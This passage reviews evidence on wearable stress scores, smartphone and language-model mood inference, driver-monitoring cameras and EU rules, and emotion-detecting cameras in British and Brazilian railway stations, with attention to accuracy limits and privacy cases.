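Critics objected that the watch was out of date. Notebookcheck notes that the Vivosmart 4 dates from about 2018 and that Garmin replaced it in 2022. The Leiden data can't show how a newer model would have performed. In *Garmin Vivosmart can’t measure stress* (2025), the5krunner also criticizes the study but doubts that Garmin's latest sensor and algorithms would have changed the result much.

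A laboratory test of the same watch supports that doubt. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) had 60 people rest and then do mentally stressful tasks while wearing the watch and a chest strap that records the heart's electrical activity. The watch's stress score differed between rest and stress, and it correlated with heart rate and RMSSD. But it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate was a better predictor.

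This fits the other main objection, that bodily arousal and felt stress are different things. Fried's Garmin has indicated stress while he was catching up with an old friend at a wedding. Siepe and colleagues describe earlier research with the same watch in which heart rate and stress scores stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

Exercise can't explain the Leiden result, because the watch gives no stress score when it detects physical activity, and the researchers treated those moments as missing data. Some defenders of the watch argue that it is right to register a workout as stressful, because exercise puts stress on the body. That's a fair point about the word "stress", but a buyer who sees "high stress" on her wrist will probably take it to mean what the students meant.

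The faulty sensor and the mismatch in meaning may both have contributed to the near-zero association. Researchers could separate the two by repeating the study with chest monitors, which time heartbeats more accurately during movement. If the association stayed near zero, more accurate watches wouldn't strengthen it.

Heart-rate variability is still useful. the5krunner recommends measuring it briefly at the same time each morning, while lying still, and following one's own values over weeks. This removes most movement errors and much of the variation caused by meals, coffee and stairs. The measurements indicate how well the body is recovering, which is a more modest claim than a continuous stress score makes.

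### What a phone can record

A phone can't usually measure a pulse all day, but it can log behaviour. A model then learns which features of the logs go with which self-reports. The table gives some patterns that Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OAK-Mind*, drew from the research literature, with an alternative explanation for each:

| Record | Typical features | Pattern associated with depression or anxiety | What else could explain it |
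|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Hours at home, distance travelled, number of places visited | More time at home, fewer different places | A broken ankle |
| Sleep | Time and length of the night's long still period | Short, disturbed or irregular sleep | A new baby |
| Calls and messages | Number and length, without the content | Fewer text messages, though not always | A friend who moved in |
| Screen use | Unlocks, minutes of use, use at night | More unlocks, more use at night | A delayed flight |

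Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, computed 59 features for the ten minutes around each mood report. The less obvious ones included the number of Wi-Fi networks in range and the variety of nearby Bluetooth devices, which can show whether somebody is with other people. A phone can therefore reveal a good deal about its owner's social life without recording speech.

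These patterns are real but weak. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), Google researchers led by Kim and Rahman used language-model agents to search large sensor datasets for such links. In a dataset of 7,497 people, they found a correlation of 0.25 between irregular sleep duration and depression, which means that irregular sleep duration accounts for only about 6% of the variation in depression. In a smaller group of students, the correlation between irregular bedtimes and depression was 0.13.

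### From StudentLife to GLOBEM

The best-known early study of this kind is StudentLife, which researchers at Dartmouth College published in 2014. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) credit it with showing that patterns in students' phone data were associated with depression, stress and academic performance. Other researchers soon reported that location data correlated with the severity of depressive symptoms.

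A model based on an association in one group of students may not work on another group. Researchers on GLOBEM, a later project at a US university, collected phone and Fitbit data from 497 people in four annual ten-week studies, with weekly mental health surveys. They then ran 18 algorithms for detecting depression across four datasets. When they trained an algorithm on some datasets and tested it on another, many results were close to chance, according to Wang and colleagues.

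A model might learn from one year's students that those who stay in their rooms tend to be depressed. If a lockdown keeps everybody in their rooms the next year, the model will flag nearly all of them. If a new timetable starts lectures at eight, early rising will stop being a sign of good health, because students will have to get up early whether or not they are well. Ji and colleagues describe a similar problem outside universities. In earlier work, models that predicted depression from location did substantially worse in a large, varied sample than in a small sample of students.

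### EmoPhone: momentary feelings over three years

GLOBEM's weekly surveys were too infrequent to track feelings that change within a day. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran a comparable test on momentary feelings. The team released its data and results in September 2026.

The researchers recruited students at one Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022, for roughly four weeks each time. After removing people with too little data, they had 282 participants, 14 of whom took part in more than one year. Participants used their own Android phones and wore a Fitbit. The phone prompted them 10 to 15 times a day to report their valence, arousal and stress, and how much their current activity was being disturbed. Participants answered about seven times a day, which produced 53,139 reports.

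The software used only sensor data from before each prompt and had to classify each report as high or low. The researchers tested it in three ways. They trained it on the earlier part of each person's data and tested it on the later part, then tested it on people it had never seen, and finally tested it on a different year. These are the best areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance:

| | Same people, later on | New people, same year | Different year |
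|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Arousal | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.564 |
| Valence | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.541 |
| Disturbance | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.537 |
| Average | 0.598 | 0.568 | 0.542 |

Given one moment of high stress and one of low stress, the best model would order them correctly about 63 times out of 100 for people whose data it was trained on, and 52 or 53 times on data from a different year. These figures are slightly inflated because each is the best result among many models.

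In 2022 the researchers also asked about eight specific feelings. Among people whose data had been used to train the model, anger was the easiest to predict, with a score of 0.673, and feeling depressed was the hardest, with a score of 0.548. The low score for feeling depressed is discouraging for detecting depression with the same sensors, although feeling depressed for an hour is different from having the disorder.

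Zhang and colleagues tried many more sophisticated training methods, designed to help a model cope with new people or conditions, but these didn't solve the problem. As groups, the methods improved on a basic neural network by less than 0.02 for new people and did not consistently beat ordinary models built from decision trees. The participants, devices, survey schedule and available sensors all changed between years, so the fall in accuracy has no single cause.

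### Mood in different countries

All of EmoPhone's participants attended the same university, so it can't be used to test how well a product works when it is used in another country. DiversityOne, a dataset from 782 students in eight countries, was made for this kind of test. Students reported their mood about every half-hour for four weeks while an app recorded data from 26 phone sensors.

Meegahapola and colleagues studied mood inference across countries. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, models did poorly when they had to work for whole populations, but could do much better when researchers adapted them to a country and its individual users. Kalpande and colleagues suggest several reasons why the same data can mean different things. For example, the number of steps people take depends on local transport and climate, and culture may affect how readily people report a bad mood.

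Kalpande and colleagues used data from 167 of these students in six countries. Their system uses federated learning, a privacy method that trains a shared model without pooling the raw data. It learns some patterns jointly and others separately for each country. They tested it on people whose data was not used in training. Training a simple version for longer raised the area under the curve from 0.553 to 0.627, and they report reaching 0.744 in the study as a whole. That is a strong result compared with EmoPhone's, but the tasks differ. Kalpande's system classified moods as positive, neutral or negative, and it also used sensor data from the five minutes after each report.

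The same study shows how a score can make a weak model look better than it is. An existing method that the researchers used for comparison had an area under the curve of 0.512, barely above chance, but an F1 score of 0.663 when weighted by how common each mood was. Students in every country mostly reported positive moods, so a model that nearly always predicted a positive mood could score well while missing the negative moods that a mental health app is meant to detect.

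### One model for everyone, or one for each person

One argument for personal models is that the relationship between stress scores and felt stress varies widely from person to person. In the Leiden study, the score rose by an average of 0.49 points for each extra point of felt stress, but the standard deviation of that increase between students was 1.29. If those differences follow a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, about a third of students had scores that fell as their felt stress rose. A general model averages these students with those whose scores rose, so the two patterns largely cancel out, whereas a model built for one student could use that student's own pattern.

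For nearly everybody, a personal model would need much more information than this stress score provides. Even if a student's score rose with felt stress more steeply than average by two standard deviations, a level that only about one in 40 students would exceed, it would rise by only about three points for each extra point of felt stress. A typical student's scores vary with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the correlation between her score and her felt stress would be only about 0.17.

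EmoPhone's results also suggest a modest benefit from training on a person's earlier data, which raised the average area under the curve from 0.568 to 0.598. The researchers still trained one model on everybody's data, so a separate model for each person might do better or worse. The larger gains from adapting to individuals in the cross-country work are encouraging, but such gains depend on how researchers divide the data. When people report their mood every half-hour, consecutive reports are usually similar, so a model tested on reports from between its training examples will score better than it would a month later. EmoPhone avoids this by always testing on later data.

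Labels for a personal model are also hard to collect. EmoPhone's participants answered seven surveys a day for about a month, which few people would do for a watch they had bought. Even then, the labels go out of date when someone changes jobs or has a child.

Comparing people with their own past behaviour takes less effort because it requires no surveys. Suppose a woman usually spends 14 hours a day at home, with a standard deviation of two hours, and today she spends 19. That is 2.5 standard deviations above her average, though it would be normal for someone who works from home. But the comparison shows only that her day was unusual. She may have stayed in for a reason unrelated to her mood, such as waiting for a plumber.

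### Language models that investigate sensor records

A person who knew her well might also consider whether she had slept badly or what had happened on similar days. PULSE lets a language model do something similar. Wang and colleagues designed it to help decide when to offer emotional support to cancer survivors, many of whom experience depression or anxiety.

The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can call eight tools that search a person's phone data. These include tools that summarise the day, compare a measurement with the person's own baseline, find similar days in their past and retrieve similar cases from other participants. Ordinary code does the counting and averaging, because language models make mistakes with tables of numbers. The model typically makes 6 to 12 calls before answering, and can choose later calls based on earlier results. For instance, if the summary shows unusually little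 movement, the model can check the previous night's sleep.

The researchers tested PULSE on 4,112 survey responses from 50 people, taken from a larger study in which participants also wrote short diary entries. The system had to judge whether positive and negative feelings were high for that person, whether the person wanted to change how they felt, and whether they were available for support. For comparison, the same language model received a fixed summary of the data and answered in one step. This table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the four questions, where guessing would score 50%:

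| | Fixed summary | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without the current diary entry | 51.5% | 63.7% |
| With the current diary entry | 60.1% | 72.5% |

The agent clearly outperformed the one-step method in both conditions. It still did better when the one-step method was run seven times and the majority answer was taken, so extra attempts alone don't explain its advantage. However, the agent could also use information that the fixed summary left out, such as comparisons with the person's baseline. The experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of letting the model choose where to look.

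The 63.7% accuracy also reflects survey answers, not just sensor data. Even without the current diary entry, the system could look up the person's earlier survey answers and see how other participants had answered in similar situations. It also kept notes on whether the person had in fact wanted support and been available for it at earlier surveys. A product would have to keep asking its users questions to get the same information.

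Including the diary raised balanced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points for both positive and negative feelings, but by only one point for availability, which probably depends more on what people are doing. A much simpler program, trained on about 16,000 labelled diary entries from other participants, came within four points of the full system on both kinds of feeling, so most of the system's accuracy on feelings came from a few sentences in a person's own words.

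Each PULSE prediction took 30 to 90 seconds and used about 88,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Because of this, the researchers tested it on only 50 people, of whom 90% were women and 94% were white. They also tested it only at moments when people had completed a survey. It is meant for moments when they haven't, and people who ignore a survey may feel worse than those who answer.

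OAK-Mind works on a longer timescale and doesn't use a diary. Ji and colleagues gave it a person's score on a two-question test for depression or anxiety, along with two weeks of phone and wearable data from before the test and two weeks from at least 50 days later. Its task was to determine whether the symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened. Four copies of a language model each analyse one kind of behaviour (sleep, activity, movement between places or phone use), using a summary of published research as a guide. Another copy combines their reports, and a last one predicts how the person would fill in the questionnaire.

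The researchers used GPT-5.4 without training it on any labelled examples. On 124 students from GLOBEM, its balanced accuracy for changes in depression was 57%, compared with 46% for the best conventional model and 33% for guessing. On 40 students from a second study, it scored 52% and the best conventional model scored 44%. For anxiety, it beat the best conventional model by only one percentage point in each group. Prompts that asked a language model for an answer directly did little better than guessing on the GLOBEM students, so dividing the task into steps seems to matter.

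These results are promising but uncertain. In the group of 40 students, each person accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, so OAK-Mind's lead in plain accuracy for depression amounts to fewer than two people. The conventional models had only 290 training examples in one group and 93 in the other, so more data might have improved them. The earlier questionnaire score is also a strong clue by itself, because someone who scored zero can't improve. The researchers didn't test a simple rule based on that score alone, so it's unclear how much the sensor data added.

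OAK-Mind also gives a written explanation for each step, which a user could check. If it interprets a drop in movement as withdrawal, she can point out that she sprained her knee. But the researchers didn't test whether the explanations describe the data accurately, and a plausible explanation could make a wrong answer harder to dismiss. Because the method needs no training, it is also easy to copy. Someone who held a student's phone records and one old questionnaire could follow the same steps with a commercial language model, without collecting new labels or asking the student.

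## Cameras that watch the driver

A camera aimed at a driver can look for dangerous signs such as closed eyes or a gaze that has left the road. These are easier to check than a stress score because, unlike stress, they can be observed directly. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) cites official US figures for 2023 of 3,275 deaths in crashes affected by distraction and another 633 in crashes that involved a drowsy driver. Investigators often can't confirm either cause, and other estimates put the combined toll at about 16,000 a year.

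### Eyelids, gaze and head position

Many systems light the driver's face with infrared, which people can't see, so the camera works in the dark without dazzling the driver. *Detecting Driver Drowsiness Based on Sensors*, a 2012 review, notes that ordinary cameras do poorly at night.

As with facial expressions, software first marks points around the eyes, nose and mouth. It often measures how far an eye is open using the eye aspect ratio, which is the height of the gap between the lids divided by the width of the eye. An eye 30 pixels wide with a gap 9 pixels high has a ratio of 0.30, which falls to 0.10 if the lid droops until the gap is 3 pixels. The ratio stays about the same when the driver leans towards the camera, because both distances grow. A similar ratio for the mouth detects yawns.

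A fixed threshold doesn't suit every face. If the software counts any eye aspect ratio below 0.20 as closed, it will misclassify a driver whose open eyes measure 0.19. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) set thresholds for each driver before the drive, which raised accuracy by 2 to 3%. A neural network in the same study told open eyes from closed ones with 99.1% accuracy. That figure doesn't measure how well the network detects drowsiness, and an alert driver may also narrow her eyes against low sun.

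The software also uses these points to estimate which way the head is facing. When a driver turns, her nose moves towards one edge of her face in the picture, and the software looks for the rotation of a standard three-dimensional head that best fits the points. To estimate gaze, it also locates the pupil. Many designs compare the pupil's position with that of the infrared lamp's small reflection on the front of the eye, because the reflection moves much less than the pupil when the eye turns. The software can then trace a line from the eyes to work out whether the driver is looking at the windscreen, a mirror or a phone in her lap.

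### PERCLOS

PERCLOS is the percentage of time that a person's eyes are at least 80% closed. If a driver's eyes are that far closed for 12 seconds out of 60, her PERCLOS for that minute is 20%. *Fatigue Driving Detection Method Based on Combination of BP Neural Network* gives an equivalent version that counts video frames. At 30 frames a second, a minute has 1,800 frames, so 360 frames with closed eyes also give a PERCLOS of 20%.

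According to Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, Wierwille and colleagues introduced the measure in 1994 to detect drowsy drivers. Later researchers have defined it differently. Some treat an eye as closed at 70% or 75% closure. Some count quick blinks, while others ignore blinks shorter than a cut-off, which ranges from a quarter of a second to half a second. Suppose the driver in the example also blinked 15 times, for 0.2 seconds each. A system that counts blinks would add three seconds and report 25% instead of 20%. A warning threshold that works in one product may therefore be wrong for another.

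PERCLOS also doesn't measure how the closures are spread over the minute. Twelve one-second closures and a single 12-second closure both give 20%, but a car at 100 km/h travels 333 metres during the long one. Subaru's DriverFocus uses both the length of closures and their share of the time. Its mildest warning is one beep and the message "take a break". The next is five beeps and "stay alert", and the strongest beeps continually until the system detects open eyes.

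### PERCLOS after a night without sleep

Researchers can test how well PERCLOS tracks the effects of drowsiness on performance. In 1998, Dinges and colleagues kept ten adults awake for 42 hours and gave them a reaction-time test that measures sustained attention. Abe reports that PERCLOS matched their lapses in attention more closely than brain signals or blinks did.

Results from driving are more mixed. These are some of the studies in Abe's review:

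| Test | Drivers | PERCLOS when drowsiness was likely |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track, after 29 hours awake | 16 people aged 21–33 | Rose |
| Closed track, after 29 hours awake | 17 people aged 50–65 | No change |
| Simulator, after a night without sleep | 22 people aged 18–26 | Rose on one device, no change on another |
| Simulator, after losing two or four hours of sleep | 41 adults, including a rested group | No change |
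| Automated driving on a motorway at night | 89 people | Rose |

The result for older drivers could mean that they stayed more alert than the younger drivers despite losing the same sleep, or that they were drowsy without their eyelids showing it. Missing their drowsiness would be a serious fault in a product that many older people buy. The simulator study with two devices used the same drivers for both, so the difference must come from the equipment or from how each device defined a closed eye. The fourth row suggests that PERCLOS may miss moderate tiredness, which is probably more common on the road than a whole night without sleep.

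Abe concludes that no single measure is yet the best marker of drowsiness in real driving and recommends combining PERCLOS with other signals. Steering and lane position are candidates that need no camera in the cabin, but *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring* (2025) points out that changes in driving tend to appear only when the driver is already quite impaired.

It is also unclear how many crashes such warnings prevent. The Autopian's *That annoying coffee cup warning light on your dashboard* discusses figures for Mazda's alert, which doesn't use a camera aimed at the driver. The safety benefit of a driver-assistance package was about three percentage points smaller with the alert, but the difference could be due to chance.

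### False alarms

Cox and her colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed 3,475 American owners of Subarus with DriverFocus in September 2024. Of the 1,163 who had recently received a drowsiness warning, 81% had at some time received one when they didn't feel drowsy, and 12% had received one when they were about to fall asleep. These are percentages of drivers rather than warnings, so somebody who had one false alarm and ten correct warnings would still count towards the 81%.

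Even a good detector will raise many false alarms if drowsiness is rare. Cox and colleagues cite a study of everyday driving in which observers found visible drowsiness in less than 2% of sampled stretches. In 1,000 stretches, a camera that wrongly flagged 5% of the alert stretches would raise about 49 false alarms and at most 20 correct ones.

Distraction is far more common. The same study found it in nearly 52% of stretches, and 97% of the owners who used the system had received at least one distraction warning in the past month. Of those, 43% felt that most or all of their warnings were false alarms. Some were probably mistaken, because when drivers described what they had been doing at the time, 37% mentioned the navigation, radio or climate controls, which take a driver's eyes off the road. Another 52% said they had been changing lanes. DriverFocus suspends the warning while the indicator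 is on, so the researchers suspect that many of these drivers hadn't signalled.

Some drivers who said they had rarely or never been looking away may have been right. Of the drivers who said this, 31% had been shifting in their seat and 13% had been touching their face or head. Both can hide the eyes from a camera while the driver is still watching the road.

The survey is limited because only 1.7% of the people invited completed it, 69% of those were over 60, and the institute designed the questions with Subaru. Still, 70% of respondents wanted the system in their next car. Among owners who had set up a personal profile, 4% had turned monitoring off in it, mostly because it gave too many alerts or annoyed them. If those drivers received many alerts because they often looked away, they needed the system most.

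*Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), a test by the British magazine What Car?, compared six new cars on a ten-mile loop. While the driver watched the road, the cars from Mazda, Lexus, Kia and Volvo gave no false distraction warnings. The MG gave two and the Leapmotor three. The Lexus gave repeated warnings until the driver raised the seat so the camera could film their eyes, and the Kia told the driver they were too tired to drive after a single yawn. One attentive lap per car is far too little to measure an error rate, but the differences were large enough for a buyer to notice on a test drive.

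### Anger, stress and mood

Some companies, including Smart Eye, want the camera that detects drowsiness to estimate feelings such as anger too. Good results on drowsiness are only weak evidence that it can.

A developer who wants to test a drowsiness detector can compare it with eyelid movements on video, missed responses, drifting out of lane and the driver's own rating of sleepiness. These don't always agree, but each gives some check on the others. With distraction, the direction of gaze is much of what matters, because a driver who is looking at her lap can't see the car in front brake. (A camera will miss a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else.)

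Anger has no comparable sign. People scowl only a minority of the times they are angry, and they also scowl at bright light. A pulse estimated from the same video wouldn't show whether a driver is angry, because such estimates were poor in the driver test described earlier and a fast pulse can have many causes.

To justify an anger detector as a safety device, a developer would also have to show that the drivers it flags go on to drive more dangerously, and that responding to the estimate helps. Estimating anger may be unnecessary. If the aim is to stop tailgating, for example, a forward-facing radar can measure the gap to the next car.

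EU law makes a similar distinction, since the European Commission's examples for the AI Act treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars, vans, buses and lorries to have separate warnings for drowsiness and distraction. Each requirement applied first to new types, meaning designs submitted for approval, and two years later to every new vehicle (European Commission, 2021, for drowsiness; European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023, for distraction).

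| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for new types | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Compulsory for all new vehicles | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Main signal | Steering, lane position or similar signs | Direction of the driver's gaze |
| Point at which the system must warn | When the driver is sleepy and making some effort to stay awake | After 3.5 seconds of looking down at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
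| What the driver can turn off | The warnings | The warnings or the whole system, depending on the manufacturer |

Warnings that a driver has turned off normally come back when she next starts the car.

The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026) calls the camera the most contentious part of the rules. The drowsiness rule doesn't require a camera, though manufacturers may use eye measurements as a supplement. The distraction rule doesn't explicitly require one either, but the system must monitor the driver's gaze, which in practice takes a camera.

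The European Commission's *Annexes* to the 2023 regulation set the time limits for distraction. The limits apply when a driver looks steeply down, for instance at a phone in her lap. A long look through a side window doesn't have to trigger a warning. In some conditions, the system may wait another 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds.

The EU sets a low standard for drowsiness warnings. In the test under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), at least ten people drive until they become sleepy and rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. A system can pass by detecting, on average, more than 40% of each person's drowsy episodes, or 35% if the test takes place on an open road. The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors but sets no numerical limit on false alarms. It attributes the modest target partly to the "relative immaturity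 of existing technologies".

In the official spot check for distraction warnings, a test driver looks at places such as their knees, the glove box and the gear lever. By default, this driver has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair. Manufacturers must also give the approval authority evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, within limits they declare. The evidence that it works for drivers with beards or glasses therefore comes mostly from the manufacturer's own tests.

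The privacy rule is much stricter. Both systems must work in a closed loop, meaning the data goes no further than the processor that decides whether to warn the driver. The systems may not continuously record or keep more data than they need for that purpose, and they must delete the data immediately after processing. No third party may have access to it at any time. The systems must also work without identifying anyone in the vehicle.

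Immediate deletion protects drivers well because it leaves nothing to sell, steal or show to an insurer. As with Amazon's Halo, it also prevents the company from learning from its customers' false alarms, so a carmaker has to recruit volunteers instead.

Enforcement could be difficult. The spot check tests whether a warning sounds when the test driver looks at their knee, but not whether the car has deleted the images. The duty to delete also applies specifically to the two warning systems. If a carmaker used the same camera to estimate the driver's mood and choose music to suit it, this would probably fall outside the rule, although the GDPR would still apply.

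### What General Motors sold and what Tesla employees shared

Carmakers have treated other data very differently. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar, which runs connected services in GM's cars. The FTC alleged that they had collected and sold precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles without properly telling owners or getting their consent.

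The behaviour data included every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, according to Hunton's *FTC issues proposed order against GM and OnStar*. GM collected it through a feature called Smart Driver, which the FTC alleged used a misleading enrolment process. GM sold the data to buyers including consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals. The FTC alleged that insurers then used those files to set prices and refuse cover. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) reports that GM ended Smart Driver less than two months after The New York Times revealed the sales.

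The Federal Trade Commission issued its final order on GM on 14 January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). For five years, GM may not give location or driving behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected vehicles, with some exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. GM must also let people in the United States request a copy of their data and its deletion.

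Reuters reported in April 2023, citing former employees, that groups of Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Tesla used staff to label images for training its driver-assistance software, and some of them shared clips they found funny or shocking, including crashes and a naked man walking up to a car. Tesla had told customers that the recordings were anonymous, but former employees said the software they used could show where a recording had been made.

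Neither case involved emotion inference. The FTC did not mention a cabin camera or mood estimates in its announcements about GM, and the scenes Reuters described were mostly outside the car. Both cases are still relevant, because a log of late-night trips and hard braking could feed the kind of model that infers mood from phone records, and to improve an emotion detector, a company would need people to look at drivers' faces and label them.

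The EU's closed-loop rule might not have prevented either practice. It covers drowsiness and distraction warnings, but GM's data came from a connected service and Tesla's came mainly from outward-facing cameras. In Europe, those drivers would have had to rely on general privacy law.

### Passengers, borrowed cars and rentals

A camera with a wide view also films passengers, which can benefit them. In FIA's *ADAC investigates sensors that could prevent crashes caused by fatigue or distraction*, the German motoring club ADAC describes cabin sensors that detect how each person is sitting, so that the car can adapt its restraint systems to them in a crash. The car can measure posture for this purpose without identifying the passengers or keeping the images.

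Estimating passengers' feelings is harder to justify, because a bored passenger doesn't put anyone in danger. Passengers are also bystanders who, in a taxi or a colleague's car, have probably never seen the car's privacy settings.

Driver monitoring can also go wrong when people share a car. DriverFocus can recognise a registered driver's face and adjust the seat, mirrors and climate, and 86% of the owners in the survey had set up a profile. If a man has turned monitoring off in his profile, the car turns it off whenever it recognises him. It could mistake his son for him and turn off warnings that the son may want. Failing to recognise the man is a safer error because the warnings stay on.

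Driving data can also go on the wrong person's record. If a woman borrows her father's car and brakes hard several times, a service like Smart Driver could add those events to a file that an insurer uses to set his premium. She has not agreed to the collection, though he may have, and the data alone might not show who was driving.

Immediate deletion means that the mandatory systems in a rental car should leave nothing about one customer for the next to find, but a face profile or phone pairing stays in the car until somebody removes it. Drowsiness warnings may also protect a renter less at first, because some systems need time to learn how a person drives. The EU's tests don't count up to 30 minutes of this learning phase, which is when someone who collects a car after an overnight flight may need the warning most.

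## Emotion cameras in railway stations

Railway companies in Britain and Brazil have connected station cameras to software that estimates emotions. Commuters can't choose a station's cameras and rarely know what software analyses the pictures, whereas drivers can compare cars before buying one and can often turn off annoying warnings.

### Network Rail's trial

Network Rail, the government-owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began testing AI cameras in 2022. Railnews (2024) lists six of its stations: Glasgow Central, Leeds, London Euston, London Waterloo, Manchester Piccadilly and Reading. Other operators apparently ran similar trials at Dawlish, Dawlish Warren and Marsden. Few people knew about the software until June 2024, when the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch released documents it had obtained through a freedom of information request (*UK train stations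 trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts*, 2024).

Cisco's *Managed Stations Service Realisation Report* (2023) is the most detailed account of the trial. Cisco, which supplied the cameras, describes 13 uses, most of them practical, such as detecting trespassers, crowded platforms and slippery floors.

For the use called "demographics", one camera at each of the six stations, usually facing the ticket barriers, took a snapshot when people crossed an invisible line in the picture. The system sent the snapshot to Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, which estimated each person's sex, age range and emotion, such as happy, sad or angry. Cisco gives the rate as one picture a second in one place and at most one every five seconds in another, which would still allow 720 pictures an hour.

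Cisco suggested that the emotion estimates could measure customer satisfaction, and that the data could help increase revenue from advertising and shops. Neither purpose relates to safety. Cisco also wrote that it viewed the emotion estimates "with more caution" than those of age and sex.

Cisco could check most of the other uses against something visible:

| Use | How Cisco checked it | Result |
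|---|---|---|
| Luggage on an escalator at Reading | People reviewed the detections | 90% accurate |
| Delivery vehicles at Reading | People compared alerts with what had happened | 85% accurate |
| Falls | Someone pretended to fall at Reading | Detected, but no real falls to test it on |
| Age, sex and emotion | No check | Unknown |

Reviewers couldn't check the demographic estimates because they couldn't tell which pictures had been sent to Amazon. The review repeated Amazon's claim of more than 80% accuracy, but added that this depended heavily on a clear view of the face. Even with the pictures, reviewers could have judged only whether passengers looked happy, not whether they were satisfied with the railway.

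The station managers were lukewarm. Those at Manchester Piccadilly and Glasgow Central thought demographic data could be useful for customer service. For safety reasons, Glasgow's management also wanted to know when a high proportion of travellers were women, which doesn't require emotion estimates. Management at Reading saw no value in the data and recommended dropping it unless Network Rail's property division found a use for it. Cisco failed to interest that division, so it couldn't quantify the advertising benefit. Since Cisco had a commercial interest in the trial's success, its doubts about demographics are more persuasive than its praise for the other uses.

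### Whether the cameras estimated emotions

In June 2024, Network Rail told the PA news agency that no analysis of emotions had taken place. Lancefield (2024) reports in *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* that the system did send images to Rekognition to record details such as sex and age range, but that this part of the programme had ended.

The denial is hard to reconcile with Cisco's report, which lists emotion among the information that Rekognition provided. However, the forms that record the managers' feedback describe the feature only as the "gender and age distribution of passengers". The pictures of passengers' faces went to Amazon, whose software may have returned emotion scores that nobody at the stations used. If so, Network Rail could fairly have said that it never acted on passengers' emotions, but not that no analysis took place.

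Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. Jake Hurfurt, the group's head of research, objected that Network Rail had mixed safety technology with "pseudoscientific tools" and had suggested using the data for advertising. His objection to mixing purposes would hold even if the tools worked, since a passenger may want cameras to look for people on the tracks but not want the railway to use her face for market research. Budapest Bank had also made the mistake of mixing purposes.

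### ViaQuatro's advertising screens

In 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed "interactive digital doors", advertising screens with cameras, at seven stations. An expert opinion from the digital rights group Access Now explains that the system detected the faces of passers-by who looked at a screen and estimated their emotion, sex and age. ViaQuatro was open in court about the system's commercial purpose. AdMobilize, the company behind the software, is based in the United States, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*.

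The Brazilian consumer group Idec sued the same year. It asked the court to ban the collection of images and biometric data without passengers' prior consent and to award at least 100 million reais in collective damages. The court soon issued an interim order that gave ViaQuatro 48 hours to switch off the cameras or pay 50,000 reais a day. The company could keep showing advertisements on the screens as long as the cameras stayed covered.

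According to the São Paulo 37th Civil Court's *Judgment* (2021), ViaQuatro argued that its system detected faces and sorted them by expression, sex and body type but did not recognise anybody. It said it stored no images, processed no personal data and collected information only for statistics. Idec replied that ViaQuatro was imposing an opinion survey on passengers without telling them.

ViaQuatro also wanted to rely on an expert report from another case, in which three individuals had sued it over the same system and lost. Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição refused to allow this because Idec and the public bodies supporting it had not been able to question that expert. Public prosecutors pointed out that ViaQuatro could have obtained a new report in this case but had given up the opportunity.

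This mattered when the judge ruled mostly for Idec on 7 May 2021. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *IDEC vs. Via Quatro* (2022), she reasoned that ViaQuatro had undoubtedly collected information but had not shown what it did with it, so its "statistics only" defence failed. She did not need to find that the company had secretly stored faces or that its software had misread them.

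The judge drew on two laws in her reasoning about consent. Brazil's data protection law gives sensitive data special protection and requires clear, specific consent to their use. The law was newer than the cameras, but she applied it because her order governed what ViaQuatro could do in future. The consumer code gives people a right to clear information about a service, and ViaQuatro had not told passengers about the cameras before or after filming them. She also found that ViaQuatro had violated passengers' right to control the use of their own image.

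The judge prohibited ViaQuatro from capturing passengers' images, sounds or other personal data through such devices without prior consent. To start again, it would also have to give passengers clear and specific information first. She set damages at 100,000 reais, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for.

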